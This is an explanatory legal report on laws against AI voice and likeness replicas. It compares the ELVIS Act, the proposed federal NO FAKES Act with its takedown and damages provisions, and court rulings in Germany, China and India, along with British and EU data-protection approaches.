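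Tennessee's statute exempts news, satire, scholarship and similar uses "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects them. The exemptions add nothing to the Constitution's existing protection, so a satirist can't tell from the statute alone whether a sketch is exempt.

### Laws in other states

Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act to cover digital replicas from January 1, 2025. Claimants can combine it with the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. The biometric law covers data collection, where publicity law is weakest, and allows at least $1,000 per violation without proof of loss. Independent musicians led by the songwriter David Woulard used both acts in suits filed in Illinois in October 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. Isbell's group also relies on both. Whether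 a music generator collects "voiceprints" when it trains on songs is open to dispute, because a model can learn to sing like many people without storing a separate profile of each.

In July 2026, Hawaii Governor Josh Green signed a law aimed at digital imitation of a person's voice, face or likeness (Maui News, *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'*, 2026). *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) also lists Washington among the states with a replica law.

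SAG-AFTRA has also won disclosure laws in New York and California for ads that use AI-generated people in place of actors. New York's took effect on June 9, 2026 and requires a conspicuous label, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the law exempts audio ads and ads for films or games that themselves use such performers. California's governor signed a similar law in September, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. New York's law does not change a person's rights under sections 50, 50-f and 51, according to the law firm MSK. An advertiser therefore still needs a real actor's consent to use a copy of them, even if the ad is labeled.

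### Where the statutes stop

Lee (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right of Publicity*, counted about 38 states that recognize the right for the living and about 20 for the dead. Quinn Emanuel, writing within weeks of him, counted about 36 and 25. The difference between these surveys, both of which predate the ELVIS Act, suggests how unsettled the law is. Most other states have a similar privacy claim for the living. A celebrity can usually get around a gap in one state's law because a national campaign also runs in California. But if a local shop uses an AI picture of a customer in a state with no publicity right, the customer has to rely on the older privacy law.

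The commercial-use requirement affects ordinary people most. An advertiser who puts someone's face on a product without permission is the easy case, and the victim doesn't have to be famous. In a 2026 suit, a lifestyle content creator accused the underwear company EBY of making a partially nude deepfake of her, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. She had agreed to be a brand ambassador but says she did not agree to the deepfake. LeBron James has the same kind of claim against the makers of a betting app that he says used AI images of him in its marketing, as gen-ai.news reported in *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026). Lee thought publicity law would probably not protect a private person in any state if somebody posted a deepfake of them shoplifting or taking drugs. The ELVIS Act may now help such a person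 in Tennessee if the fake includes their voice.

Celebrities lose more from the exemption for expressive works. Lee concluded that in most states an estate could probably stop a deepfake Humphrey Bogart from selling vape pens, but that an unauthorized romantic comedy starring a virtual Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie would be much harder to stop. He thought a few states might treat the film as a taking of the actors' performances, but even those would probably allow it if it was biographical. He also doubted that publicity law could stop the Drake imitation. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade, so it also leaves out most performances in films and recorded music.

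California also exempts political campaigns. A campaign that generates a realistic video of a nurse endorsing its candidate doesn't need her consent under section 3344, no matter how many people see it. The difference between famous and ordinary people is even clearer after death. In California and New York, if a person's identity had no commercial value, the family has no right to enforce.

### Which state's law applies

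An imitation posted online reaches every state at once, and the states disagree about what is lawful. Lee's examples include celebrity impersonators. Nevada permits them by statute, but their unauthorized shows can violate the law in New Jersey, Tennessee and California. A court held that an unauthorized Frank Sinatra tribute show in Las Vegas violated his family's rights, but only because it decided that Nevada's law did not apply. According to Bloomberg Law's *Michael Jackson Rights Lawsuit Between Estate, Tribute Act Ends* (2026), Michael Jackson's estate and a tribute act called "MJ Live" agreed in March 2026 to drop a similar dispute in Nevada, so the court never had to choose between the states' laws.

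Courts have often applied the law of the state where a dead person was domiciled. Marilyn Monroe's heirs lost in 2012 because a federal appeals court treated her as domiciled in New York when she died, and New York then had no right of publicity for the dead. This rule gives each dead person one state's law, which heirs can't change. For living people, New York's section 51 covers uses within the state wherever the claimant lives, which helps celebrities because their images appear in many states. Private people can in theory use such laws too, but they would have to pay a lawyer to find out which state's law is worth using.

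### The first cases

Johnny Cash's estate filed the first case under the ELVIS Act in November 2025, according to The Licensing Letter, though the case does not involve AI. The estate alleges that Coca-Cola's advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound as much like him as possible in a football commercial. Coca-Cola answered in May 2026 that the voice in the ad is not Cash's, which is true but may not be a defense because the statute also covers simulations. It also argued that the First Amendment and federal law bar the claim, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The case could settle what "simulation" means before any court considers a voice model.

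Presley's rights holders sued the AI company Suno in a California federal court in November 2026 under the ELVIS Act and copyright law, submitting nearly 50 recorded examples, according to Henderson (2026) in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. They want damages and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in Suno's datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists or songs. The court may have to decide whether a Tennessee statute applies to a company that did its work outside Tennessee.

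Suno argued in the Isbell case that using an artist's name to describe a musical style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, and The Chicks and fifteen other artists joined the suit (Houghton, November 30, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The musicians still have to prove that Suno used their identities, and a style that many singers share will be harder to claim than a voice that listeners recognize as one person's.

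## The proposed federal right: the NO FAKES Act

In July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Congress for a federal right against digital replicas, partly because state laws have gaps and conflict with one another. The Office, which administers copyright law, had invited public comments on AI the year before and received more than 10,000. A group of senators had already published a draft of such a right, and later versions became the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). The current bill, S. 4591, cleared a Senate committee in June 2026 but has not become law.

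### Why the Copyright Office asked for a new law

The Office's main objection to state publicity laws was that they focus on commercial uses, which leaves out much of the harm that replicas do. It also objected that some states protect only people whose identities have commercial value, or protect only a person's actual voice.

Federal law did not fill these gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a replica that misleads consumers. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, lets people sue over a false endorsement, but most federal courts require evidence that consumers know who the claimant is. The Federal Communications Commission has ruled that cloned voices in scam robocalls are illegal, but it has no similar power over websites where users post videos. A woman whose former partner posts a sexual deepfake of her would probably get no help from any of these.

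The Office did not propose extending copyright to faces and voices, partly because it thought copyright was unsuited to protecting a voice. Nobody authors their own voice, which comes from biology, environment and, for performers, training. The Office also thought that copyright exists to encourage authors to create new works, whereas a replica right should protect artists' livelihoods, the dignity of living people and the public's security against fraud. These purposes can call for different rules. An author can sell a copyright outright, but the Office advised Congress to let people license their replicas but not sell the whole right, much as people can waive their privacy but not sell it.

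Copyright law might get in the way of protecting voices. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, sound-alike recordings do not infringe the original recording, and some defendants have argued that this rule also displaces state laws against voice imitation. A federal appeals court in California rejected this argument twice, but a federal court in Michigan dismissed a band's claim over its distinctive sound in a video game on similar grounds. New York and Louisiana copied the sound-alike exception into their own replica laws, presumably to avoid a conflict. The Copyright Office thought the worry was misplaced but asked Congress to settle the question explicitly, which S. 4591 does not do. The argument concerns only state law, so it would not affect the new federal right, but people suing under state law would still have to answer it.

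### What the bill covers

The bill's lead sponsors are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced their original text with a manager's amendment, a package of changes the sponsors had prepared. The reported bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), prints the original text followed by the current text.

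The bill's current text defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. It must be part of a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person either did not perform or appear, or did so but the replica materially changes the fundamental character of their performance or appearance. "Heart on My Sleeve" fits this definition, as does a realistic face swap.

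The definition covers less than many state publicity laws do. It doesn't include a person's name, a cartoon of them or an artist's style. The Copyright Office had advised against protecting style, partly because later artists need to build on it. The definition also excludes human impersonators, so the bill would not have helped Bette Midler against Ford and would not help Johnny Cash's estate against Coca-Cola. Samples and remixes authorized by the copyright holder are excluded too, even if the singer dislikes them.

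Every person, famous or not, has the right, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone used the replica commercially. The Tennessee teenager whose classmate posts a fake picture of her may have no claim under the ELVIS Act but would probably have one under the bill. A living actor whose replica appears in a stranger's film has no claim under California's section 3344 but would also have one. The right is a form of property, but its owner can't sell it while alive or, since the manager's amendment, lose it to creditors in bankruptcy. The owner can license it for up to ten years, and heirs can keep it for up to 70.

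A person or company is liable for making a replica available to the public without authorization, for example by posting or broadcasting it. Making one in private is not a violation. The Office had recommended this limit because private copies are usually harmless and artists may want to experiment. The bill gives singers no say over the use of their recordings to train a general voice model, which is where copyright is strongest. (It does have separate provisions on products designed to imitate particular people, and it exempts news, satire, biography and some other uses.)

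People who post replicas are liable only if they knew that the material was a replica and that its subject had not agreed to it, or if they deliberately avoided finding out. Ghostwriter977 plainly knew both things about "Heart on My Sleeve". Someone who shares a fake believing it is real is not liable if they take it down as soon as they can after learning it is fake. A site that hosts users' uploads has more protection, since it is liable only after receiving a proper notice or a court order, or after deliberately avoiding one.

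The manager's amendment added a defense for accidental resemblance, a problem that the advocacy group Public Knowledge had raised with the Copyright Office. Image generators invent faces, and some will match a real person by chance. Suppose a studio generates a shopkeeper for a film who looks exactly like a nurse in Ohio. Once the nurse writes to the studio, it can no longer claim it didn't know about him. Under the amendment, it is still not liable to him if the resemblance is purely coincidental and he lacks either public recognition or a commercially valuable likeness. The studio could not use this defense against a well-known actor whose likeness has commercial value, so fame matters here even though the bill otherwise ignores it. The amendment also excludes characters that players customize in video games from the definition of uploaded material, which should spare game companies some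 of the work of policing them.

### How a takedown would work

If the bill became law and somebody uploaded a new song in a clone of Drake's voice to YouTube, Universal could complain on his behalf. Like the ELVIS Act, the bill lets a company with an exclusive recording contract enforce an artist's right. Universal would send a notice to the agent YouTube had registered with the Copyright Office. The notice would have to identify Drake, give the location of the song, and state Universal's good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exemptions applies. Universal would not have to own anything in the song, so it would not need a producer tag like the one its 2023 complaint relied on.

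YouTube would then have to remove the song as soon as "technologically and practically feasible", and take reasonable steps to tell Universal and the uploader promptly. The bill sets no deadline in hours or days. The uploader could try to get the song restored by sending a notarized counter-notice.

YouTube would also have to make a digital fingerprint of the song, a short code that identifies one particular piece of material, and use it to remove matching copies that users upload after it has processed the notice. Copies already on the site when Universal complained would need their own notices. Universal would still avoid much of the one-by-one reporting it did in 2023.

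The fingerprint must be so precise that a false match is practically impossible. The bill's example is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file into a string of characters. Changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different string. YouTube would therefore be very unlikely to block an innocent song by mistake, but a re-uploader could avoid a match by trimming half a second of silence or saving the file in another format. A host may choose a more flexible method, such as comparing the sound itself, if it meets the same standard of certainty. Because this is optional, hosts have little legal reason to catch altered copies, and Universal would have to report each one.

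If Universal wanted to sue an anonymous uploader, it could ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering YouTube to identify the uploader. No judge would have to approve the subpoena, but Universal would have to swear that it would use the information only to protect its rights under the bill.

The sponsors took most of this procedure from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that created copyright's notice-and-takedown system, but changed several parts.

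| | Copyright, under the DMCA | Replicas, under S. 4591 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for complaints | A host registers one if it wants protection | Sites built on user uploads must register one; other services may |
| Time for removal | "Expeditiously" | As soon as feasible |
| Knowledge without a notice | A host can lose protection by ignoring obvious infringement | Does not make a host liable for user uploads |
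| Re-uploads | No duty to look for them | Sites built on user uploads must remove exact matches |
| Repeat offenders | Every host needs a policy for closing their accounts | Only services that register by choice need one, and search engines do not |
| Knowingly false notices | Actual losses and legal fees | At least $25,000, even for a sender who merely failed to consider the issues in good faith |
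| Anonymous uploaders | A court clerk can order a host to identify them | The same |

The two systems also treat a host that ignores a notice differently. Under the DMCA, the host loses its safe harbor, but the copyright owner still has to prove that it is legally responsible for the user's infringement. Under the bill, keeping an unauthorized replica online after a valid notice is itself a violation. The DMCA is stricter when there has been no notice, because a host can lose its safe harbor by ignoring obvious infringement. The Copyright Office advised Congress not to copy this "red flag" rule, which courts had found hard to interpret, but it did want hosts to act on replicas they actually knew about. The bill requires less, so a video site whose moderator notices an obvious fake of a private person can leave it up until the victim finds it and complains.

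Hosts would also lose a defense they have today. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group, told senators that some platforms had cited section 230 when they refused to remove fakes. S. 4591 therefore classifies the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of section 230, as the Office had recommended.

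### The damages in numbers

A successful claimant would get either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sum depends on who published the replica and, for an online service, on whether it made a good-faith effort to run the takedown system. The table assumes that each play of a replica counts as one transmission.

| Defendant | Rate | One fake, played 1,000 times | Twenty such fakes |
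|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Online service that made the effort | $25,000 per work | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 | $15 million |

Without the cap, the 15 million TikTok views of "Heart on My Sleeve" would come to $75 billion in damages. A careless online service reaches the cap after 150 plays of a song, so it owes no more for a song played 15 million times than for one played 150 times. The cap therefore gives a service more reason to worry about ignoring many small fakes than about ignoring one famous one. A service that responds properly to every notice owes nothing.

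The bill limits a host's liability to actual losses if the host has registered an agent and reasonably believes that the material is not a replica. This limit doesn't cover a host that recognizes a replica but wrongly thinks it is satire, so a host that is unsure whether a replica is satire takes less risk by removing it.

Except against a careless online service, the fixed sums are lower than the $150,000 per work that a copyright owner can get for willful infringement, but they are easier to claim because a living person would not have to register anything first. A court would also have to order a losing defendant to pay the winner's legal fees, while a losing claimant would pay the defendant's fees only if the suit was in bad faith. In California, the losing side pays in every publicity case under section 3344. If the Tennessee teenager won under the bill, the classmate would owe at least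 $5,000 plus legal fees, neither of which the ELVIS Act offers, though collecting the money may be difficult. The court could also order the classmate to take the picture down and, if he acted with malice or fraud, award punitive damages.

### What would happen to state laws

The Copyright Office advised Congress not to displace state laws, so that states could still offer more protection than the federal minimum. Film studios and music streaming services had asked for a single national rule. As a compromise, S. 4591 would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, unless the claim already existed on January 2, 2025. States could still pass laws on sexually explicit replicas and on replicas related to elections.

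Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, as would California's law on replicas of dead performers and the Illinois amendment, which both took effect one day before the cutoff. Hawaii's 2026 law would no longer apply to films and music. New York would be a harder case, because its legislature abolished the disclaimer exception for replicas of dead performers only in December 2025. A court might have to decide whether the federal law restored that exception.

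State laws on replicas in advertising and on merchandise would remain, whenever they were passed, because an advertisement is not usually an expressive work. But the bill does not define "expressive work", and many online videos are partly entertainment and partly paid promotion. The Office had warned that displacing only some state laws would lead to long disputes over which state claims remained. A claimant in Tennessee would have both a state and a federal claim over a fake song. A state with no such law in January 2025 could no longer create one, though the federal claim would be available in every state.

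### Who supports it

The bill's supporters include companies that are fighting each other over copyright. S&P Global (2026) described a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, and The Washington Times (2026) named OpenAI and TikTok among the endorsers. The bill would give record labels a legal claim even when they own nothing in the fake. The RIAA, their trade group, also cited the White House's support for the bill in its legislative framework for AI (*Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Film studios had asked the Copyright Office for fixed exceptions, so that producers would know in advance what is lawful. The Office preferred a test that courts would apply case by case, but the bill's sponsors chose the studios' approach.

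AI companies have their own reasons to support the bill. OpenAI told the Office in 2024 that it wanted a safe harbor for developers that do not induce users to make unauthorized replicas and that take active steps to monitor and limit harmful uses. S. 4591 would protect developers more than that. A developer whose product is not designed or marketed to imitate particular people would not be liable for replicas that its users publish, and it would have no duty to monitor them. Supporting the bill also would not weaken OpenAI's position in its copyright cases, because the bill leaves the law on training unchanged. Sites like TikTok would face new claims, but only after receiving a notice.

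### The bill in Congress

The 2023 discussion draft was broader than the current bill. It covered making a replica as well as publishing one, had no safe harbor for hosts and left all state laws in place. Coons, Blackburn and two colleagues introduced the first full bill in 2024 (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals’ Voices and Likenesses*, 2024). They introduced another in April 2025, which included a takedown procedure by the time of a Senate hearing the next month (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

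Sixteen senators, eight from each party, introduced S. 4591 on May 20, 2026. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the matching House bill, H.R. 8915. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* notes that the new version exempts nonprofit libraries, as well as accredited nonprofit schools when their activity is noncommercial.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, as IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reported. But according to The Washington Times, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt wanted more protection for free speech before the full Senate took up the bill. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wanted to make sure the duties it imposes were reasonable for music streaming services, video game developers and sites that host users'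 material.

On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual vote but fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill could apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz and Blackburn had also fallen out over a failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and Cruz had recently told Trump that a wider package that would have included the NO FAKES Act could not pass the Senate.

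Blackburn replied to Cruz that the bill was a tool against online scams and would not threaten speech. It would help against an AI imitation of a celebrity promoting a fraudulent investment on social media. But it may do little about a criminal who clones a man's voice for one phone call to his grandmother, since a private call is hard to describe as making a replica available to the public.

Another attempt to pass the bill failed on November 17, again because of an objection. Senate leaders could still schedule a debate and an ordinary vote. But if both chambers have not passed the bill by the time the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

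## The case for personality rights: Germany, China, India and others

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act start from property, whereas supporters of personality rights regard a face or voice as part of the person. In the supporters' view, people can allow particular uses of it, for money if they like, but can't give up the right itself.

Courts in Berlin and Beijing have already applied this broad right to AI voices. But courts often have to weigh each case on its facts, so a satirist or developer may not know in advance what is legal.

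### Germany

Germany's rule on pictures comes from a 1907 copyright law, the Kunsturhebergesetz (KUG). Parliament replaced most of it in 1965 but kept the sections that protect people shown in pictures. Under section 22, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's portrait without their consent. If the person was paid to pose, the law presumes consent in case of doubt. For ten years after a person's death, close relatives must consent instead. Section 22 doesn't mention advertising, profit or fame, so a German teenager whose classmate posted a realistic fake picture of her would probably have a claim.

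Section 23 allows publication without consent of portraits from contemporary history, which covers much news about public figures, and of pictures that show people only incidentally beside a landscape or at a public gathering. It also exempts portraits that nobody commissioned, if publishing them serves a higher interest of art. None of these exceptions applies if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown, and a deceptive fake can easily do that. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom, over a satirical photomontage in which readers could see that the scene was a joke but not that the proportions of his face had been subtly altered.

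The KUG covers only pictures. Voices fall under the general personality right, which German judges developed in the 1950s from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. This right has no fixed boundaries, and courts must weigh the claimant's interests against the defendant's in each case.

In 2025 a Berlin court heard a case about a cloned voice. The claimant was a voice actor who had dubbed Bruce Willis into German, according to the law firm FGvW's *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence*. Another firm's summary, CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2026), names him as Lehmann, although he sued the owner of a YouTube channel, not YouTube. The owner, who had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop, had published two satirical videos about the German government with an AI narrator that sounded like Lehmann's Willis. After a warning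 letter, the owner promised to stop but refused to pay.

The YouTuber said that he had chosen a heroic-sounding voice from an AI program and bought the right to use it. He also argued that listeners would think of Willis rather than Lehmann. The regional court, LG Berlin II (2025), rejected these arguments. It treated the synthetic voice like a human impersonator, following a 1989 Hamburg decision about an imitation of a dead comedian. The court reasoned that many listeners would assume Lehmann had narrated the videos, and some had named him in the comments. Hardly anyone would credit Willis, since most people know he isn't German. Buying the voice rights made no difference because nothing suggested that Lehmann had let the software company make or sell the voice.

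The court accepted that the videos had some satirical content, but the satire was about the government, not Lehmann. Under the judgment, the YouTuber could still mock the government in a different voice. He had used Lehmann's voice to attract viewers, and each video ended by referring them to the shop. The shop sold "woke zero" T-shirts, so viewers might also conclude that Lehmann shared its owner's politics.

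Lehmann won €4,000 (€2,000 per video) plus about €1,156 in legal fees. The court based the damages on the license fee that reasonable parties would have agreed on. A witness who had found him work for years testified that he was the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and that fees for video advertisements started at about €1,800. Lehmann did not have to show that he would have accepted the job. Under the NO FAKES Act, an individual who made two such videos would owe at least $10,000, roughly twice Lehmann's €4,000.

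German law doesn't let a star control every imitation. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, ruled against Tina Turner, who had objected to posters for a tribute show with a lookalike singer. Artistic freedom protected the posters because they did not suggest that Turner was taking part in the show or supported it. The voice in the Berlin videos did give that impression, and the owner had not labeled it as AI-generated.

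### China

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a separate book on personality rights. Article 1018 defines a likeness as any external image by which people can identify someone, whether in a video, a drawing or another medium. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent, and specifically forbids falsifying a person's image with information technology. Because the ban covers making an image, it is stricter on its face than the NO FAKES Act or the KUG, which focus on publication. The Code has exceptions for purposes such as teaching and news reporting, but no express exception for satire. Article 1023 applies the protection of likeness to a person's voice. Under Article 992, people cannot waive, transfer or inherit personality rights, although they can license the use of their likeness.

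The Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to a synthetic voice in April 2024. Yin, a dubbing artist, discovered that recordings in his voice that he had never made were circulating on popular apps, and traced them to a text-to-speech product. A media company had once hired him to record audio and owned the copyright in it. The company passed the audio to a software company, which used it to build a voice that could read out any text. China IP Law Update's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* (2024) describes the role of each of the five defendants.

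| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and licensed them for AI use | Damages, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Built the voice and sold it | Damages and an apology |
| Platform company | Offered the voice to its own users | Apology only |
| Cloud service | Hosted the product for sale | Neither |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the platform company | Neither |

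The software company argued that nobody could identify Yin from an AI voice. The platform company added that watermarks in synthetic speech cut its connection with any real person. The judges listened to the product in court and found its timbre, intonation and pronunciation very close to Yin's. They held that a person's right extends to an AI voice if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can link the voice to that person. Yin therefore didn't have to be known to the general public.

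The media company thought its copyright allowed it to license the recordings for AI. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to authorize an AI version of the speaker's voice. Only Yin could give that permission, and nobody had asked him. Article 1019 of the Code similarly forbids the owner of a portrait to publish it without the sitter's consent. These rules address the problem that session singers and actors have with copyright.

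Yin asked for 600,000 yuan and won 250,000, about $35,000 at the time, according to WIPO's summary. The product was already off the market, so the court did not order anyone to stop using the voice. The platform company paid nothing because it had bought the voice at a reasonable price and had reason to believe the seller had permission. A performer in Yin's position may therefore have to find the company that built the voice to get compensation. The YouTuber in Berlin had also bought the voice he used, but he had to pay because Lehmann claimed the value of the use, a claim that does not depend on fault.

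In May 2025 China's highest court published the ruling as a "typical case", a signal that lower courts should decide similar disputes the same way. The National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) translates the court's explanation, which describes the voice as a matter of personal dignity.

### India

India has no statute that names a personality right, but celebrities regularly assert one in court. According to *Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026), in almost any week of 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality was asking the Delhi High Court to stop people online from using their face.

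Indian judges derived personality rights from the constitution. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled on a magazine's plan to publish the life story of Auto Shankar, a convicted murderer. It allowed the magazine to rely on public records, but held that the right to life and liberty includes a right to privacy, and that people can sue when someone uses their name or likeness without consent, whether for advertising or not. High courts later extended this reasoning to celebrities' commercial interests, first in cases about merchandise and then, in 2023, in a case about AI imitations of the actor Anil Kapoor.

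In July 2024 the singer Arijit Singh sued AI companies, merchants, a pub and others, including unidentified people, in Mumbai. One AI platform let users convert any recording into Singh's voice, using a dataset of 456 of his songs. Another listed voice models under his name and photograph. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024), Justice R.I. Chagla of the Bombay High Court held that offering, without a celebrity's permission, a tool that converts any voice into theirs itself violates the celebrity's rights. A claimant must be a celebrity, be identifiable from the use, and show that the defendant acted for commercial gain. The 1994 decision did not limit the claim to famous people or commercial uses, so the right has narrowed in these respects as judges have adapted it to celebrities.

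Chagla's order is very broad in other respects. It barred the defendants from exploiting Singh's "vocal style and technique" and his manner of singing, which amounts to protecting style, something the U.S. Copyright Office had advised against. Chagla was more careful with speech. He refused to order the removal of whole videos that taught people to clone voices, and told their makers only to cut the references to Singh.

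The order bound the defendants, including the unidentified ones, but Chagla made it without hearing them. It was to last less than six weeks unless the court renewed it. It also required registrars to lock two web addresses containing Singh's name, and required online marketplaces to identify the sellers of his merchandise. Chagla said the order could work as a "dynamic injunction", which a claimant can extend to new copies without starting another suit.

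Other judges have followed him. In 2025 the Bombay High Court relied on Singh's case when it protected the singer Asha Bhosle against the AI company Mayk and others. Some of the defendants didn't appear, and the judge thought this strengthened her claim, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse* (2025). The same court gave the actress Shruti Haasan an interim order in 2026, according to Joshi's *Bombay High Court grants actress Shruti Haasan interim relief*. The Delhi High Court protected the actress Kriti Sanon against sexually explicit AI images, impersonation and unauthorized merchandise, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon’s Personality Rights* (2026).

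The Delhi court has also begun to adjust the limits of the right. It left room for noncommercial fan activity when it protected the actor Hrithik Roshan, according to Supreme Today's *Personality Rights and Digital Media*. In January 2026 it held that a person who is not a celebrity can qualify with a "noticeable presence" in entertainment, according to Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*. This helps minor performers but not people outside entertainment, such as nurses or students.

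Most of these orders are temporary, and judges often make them before the other side has argued its case. Because later judges cite the earlier orders, much of the Indian law on AI imitation rests on arguments that no defendant has seriously contested. There are exceptions, such as the permanent Delhi order over deepfakes of the television journalist Rajat Sharma that Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*.

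### Britain's gap

English law has no general right in one's own image, so people have to rely on other claims, which Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* describes as a patchwork. Celebrities can use passing off, the rule against misrepresenting one's goods as connected with somebody else. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case against a radio station that had doctored a photograph so that he seemed to be listening to it. He had to show that the public would think he had endorsed the station, which an unknown person would struggle to do.

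The British government accepted in March 2026 that copyright and performers' rights do not deal adequately with digital replicas. Its report to Parliament mentioned a new "personality right" as one option, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Denmark's government, by contrast, has proposed using copyright law. The British government promised a consultation for the summer but had made no firm decisions, as Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) noted.

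Performers were still pressing for the right at the end of November. More than 6,000 people, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, signed an open letter (Bryant, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, 2026). The actors' union Equity organized the letter and addressed it to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. The signatories want a right over appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement that would belong to politicians and the public as well as performers (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026). The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" goes too far, since passing off and data protection law already cover some replicas. But a British actor may have little legal protection if a stranger's film uses their replica without implying endorsement. The proposed right would also go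 well beyond the NO FAKES Act by covering mannerisms and movement.

### What data protection adds

Chopra, Sony and Chopra (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and Personality Rights*, describe the European Union as relying on data protection and privacy law where the United States relies on the right of publicity. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph or recording of an identifiable person is personal data. An organization that collects, stores or uses it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The Berlin court considered whether publishing Lehmann's cloned voice was also a use of his personal data, and concluded that the result would be the same because he had not consented and his interests outweighed the YouTuber's.

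The main advantage of data protection for people who want control over AI is that it applies before a model produces anything. A developer that copies Lehmann's recordings into a training set is already processing his data. He can ask what the company holds, object to its use and, in some circumstances, require the company to delete it. He can also complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rights don't depend on fame, and Britain kept a similar law after leaving the EU, so data protection is one of the few claims open to an unknown British person.

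But data protection does not give people a veto over training. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, because it accepted the company's claim of a legitimate interest. The GDPR also doesn't cover dead people or purely personal activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a teenager who makes a fake for himself on his own computer. And deleting a singer's recordings from a dataset may not remove a trained model's ability to imitate her.

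### Small awards and foreign developers

Personality rights have so far cost AI companies very little. The larger of the two awards was the Beijing court's 250,000 yuan, and the media company and the software company shared the payment. In Berlin, the license-fee method meant the YouTuber paid about what permission would have cost, plus legal costs. If most imitators never face a claim, awards this small give them little reason to ask first. The license-fee method also favors people who already sell their voices, because a court has no usual fee to consult for a nurse, for example. German courts can award separate compensation for serious violations of dignity, which would matter more to the nurse if someone published a sexual fake of her.

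Protection for people who aren't famous also varies more than it should under the dignity argument. A German or Chinese claimant mainly has to be recognizable, and for a student in a fake picture passed around a school, recognition by classmates may be enough. India's recent orders would do little for the same student, although she could argue from the 1994 privacy ruling. Since 2022, South Korea's unfair-competition law has protected names, faces and voices against unauthorized commercial use, but only if they are widely known and have economic value.

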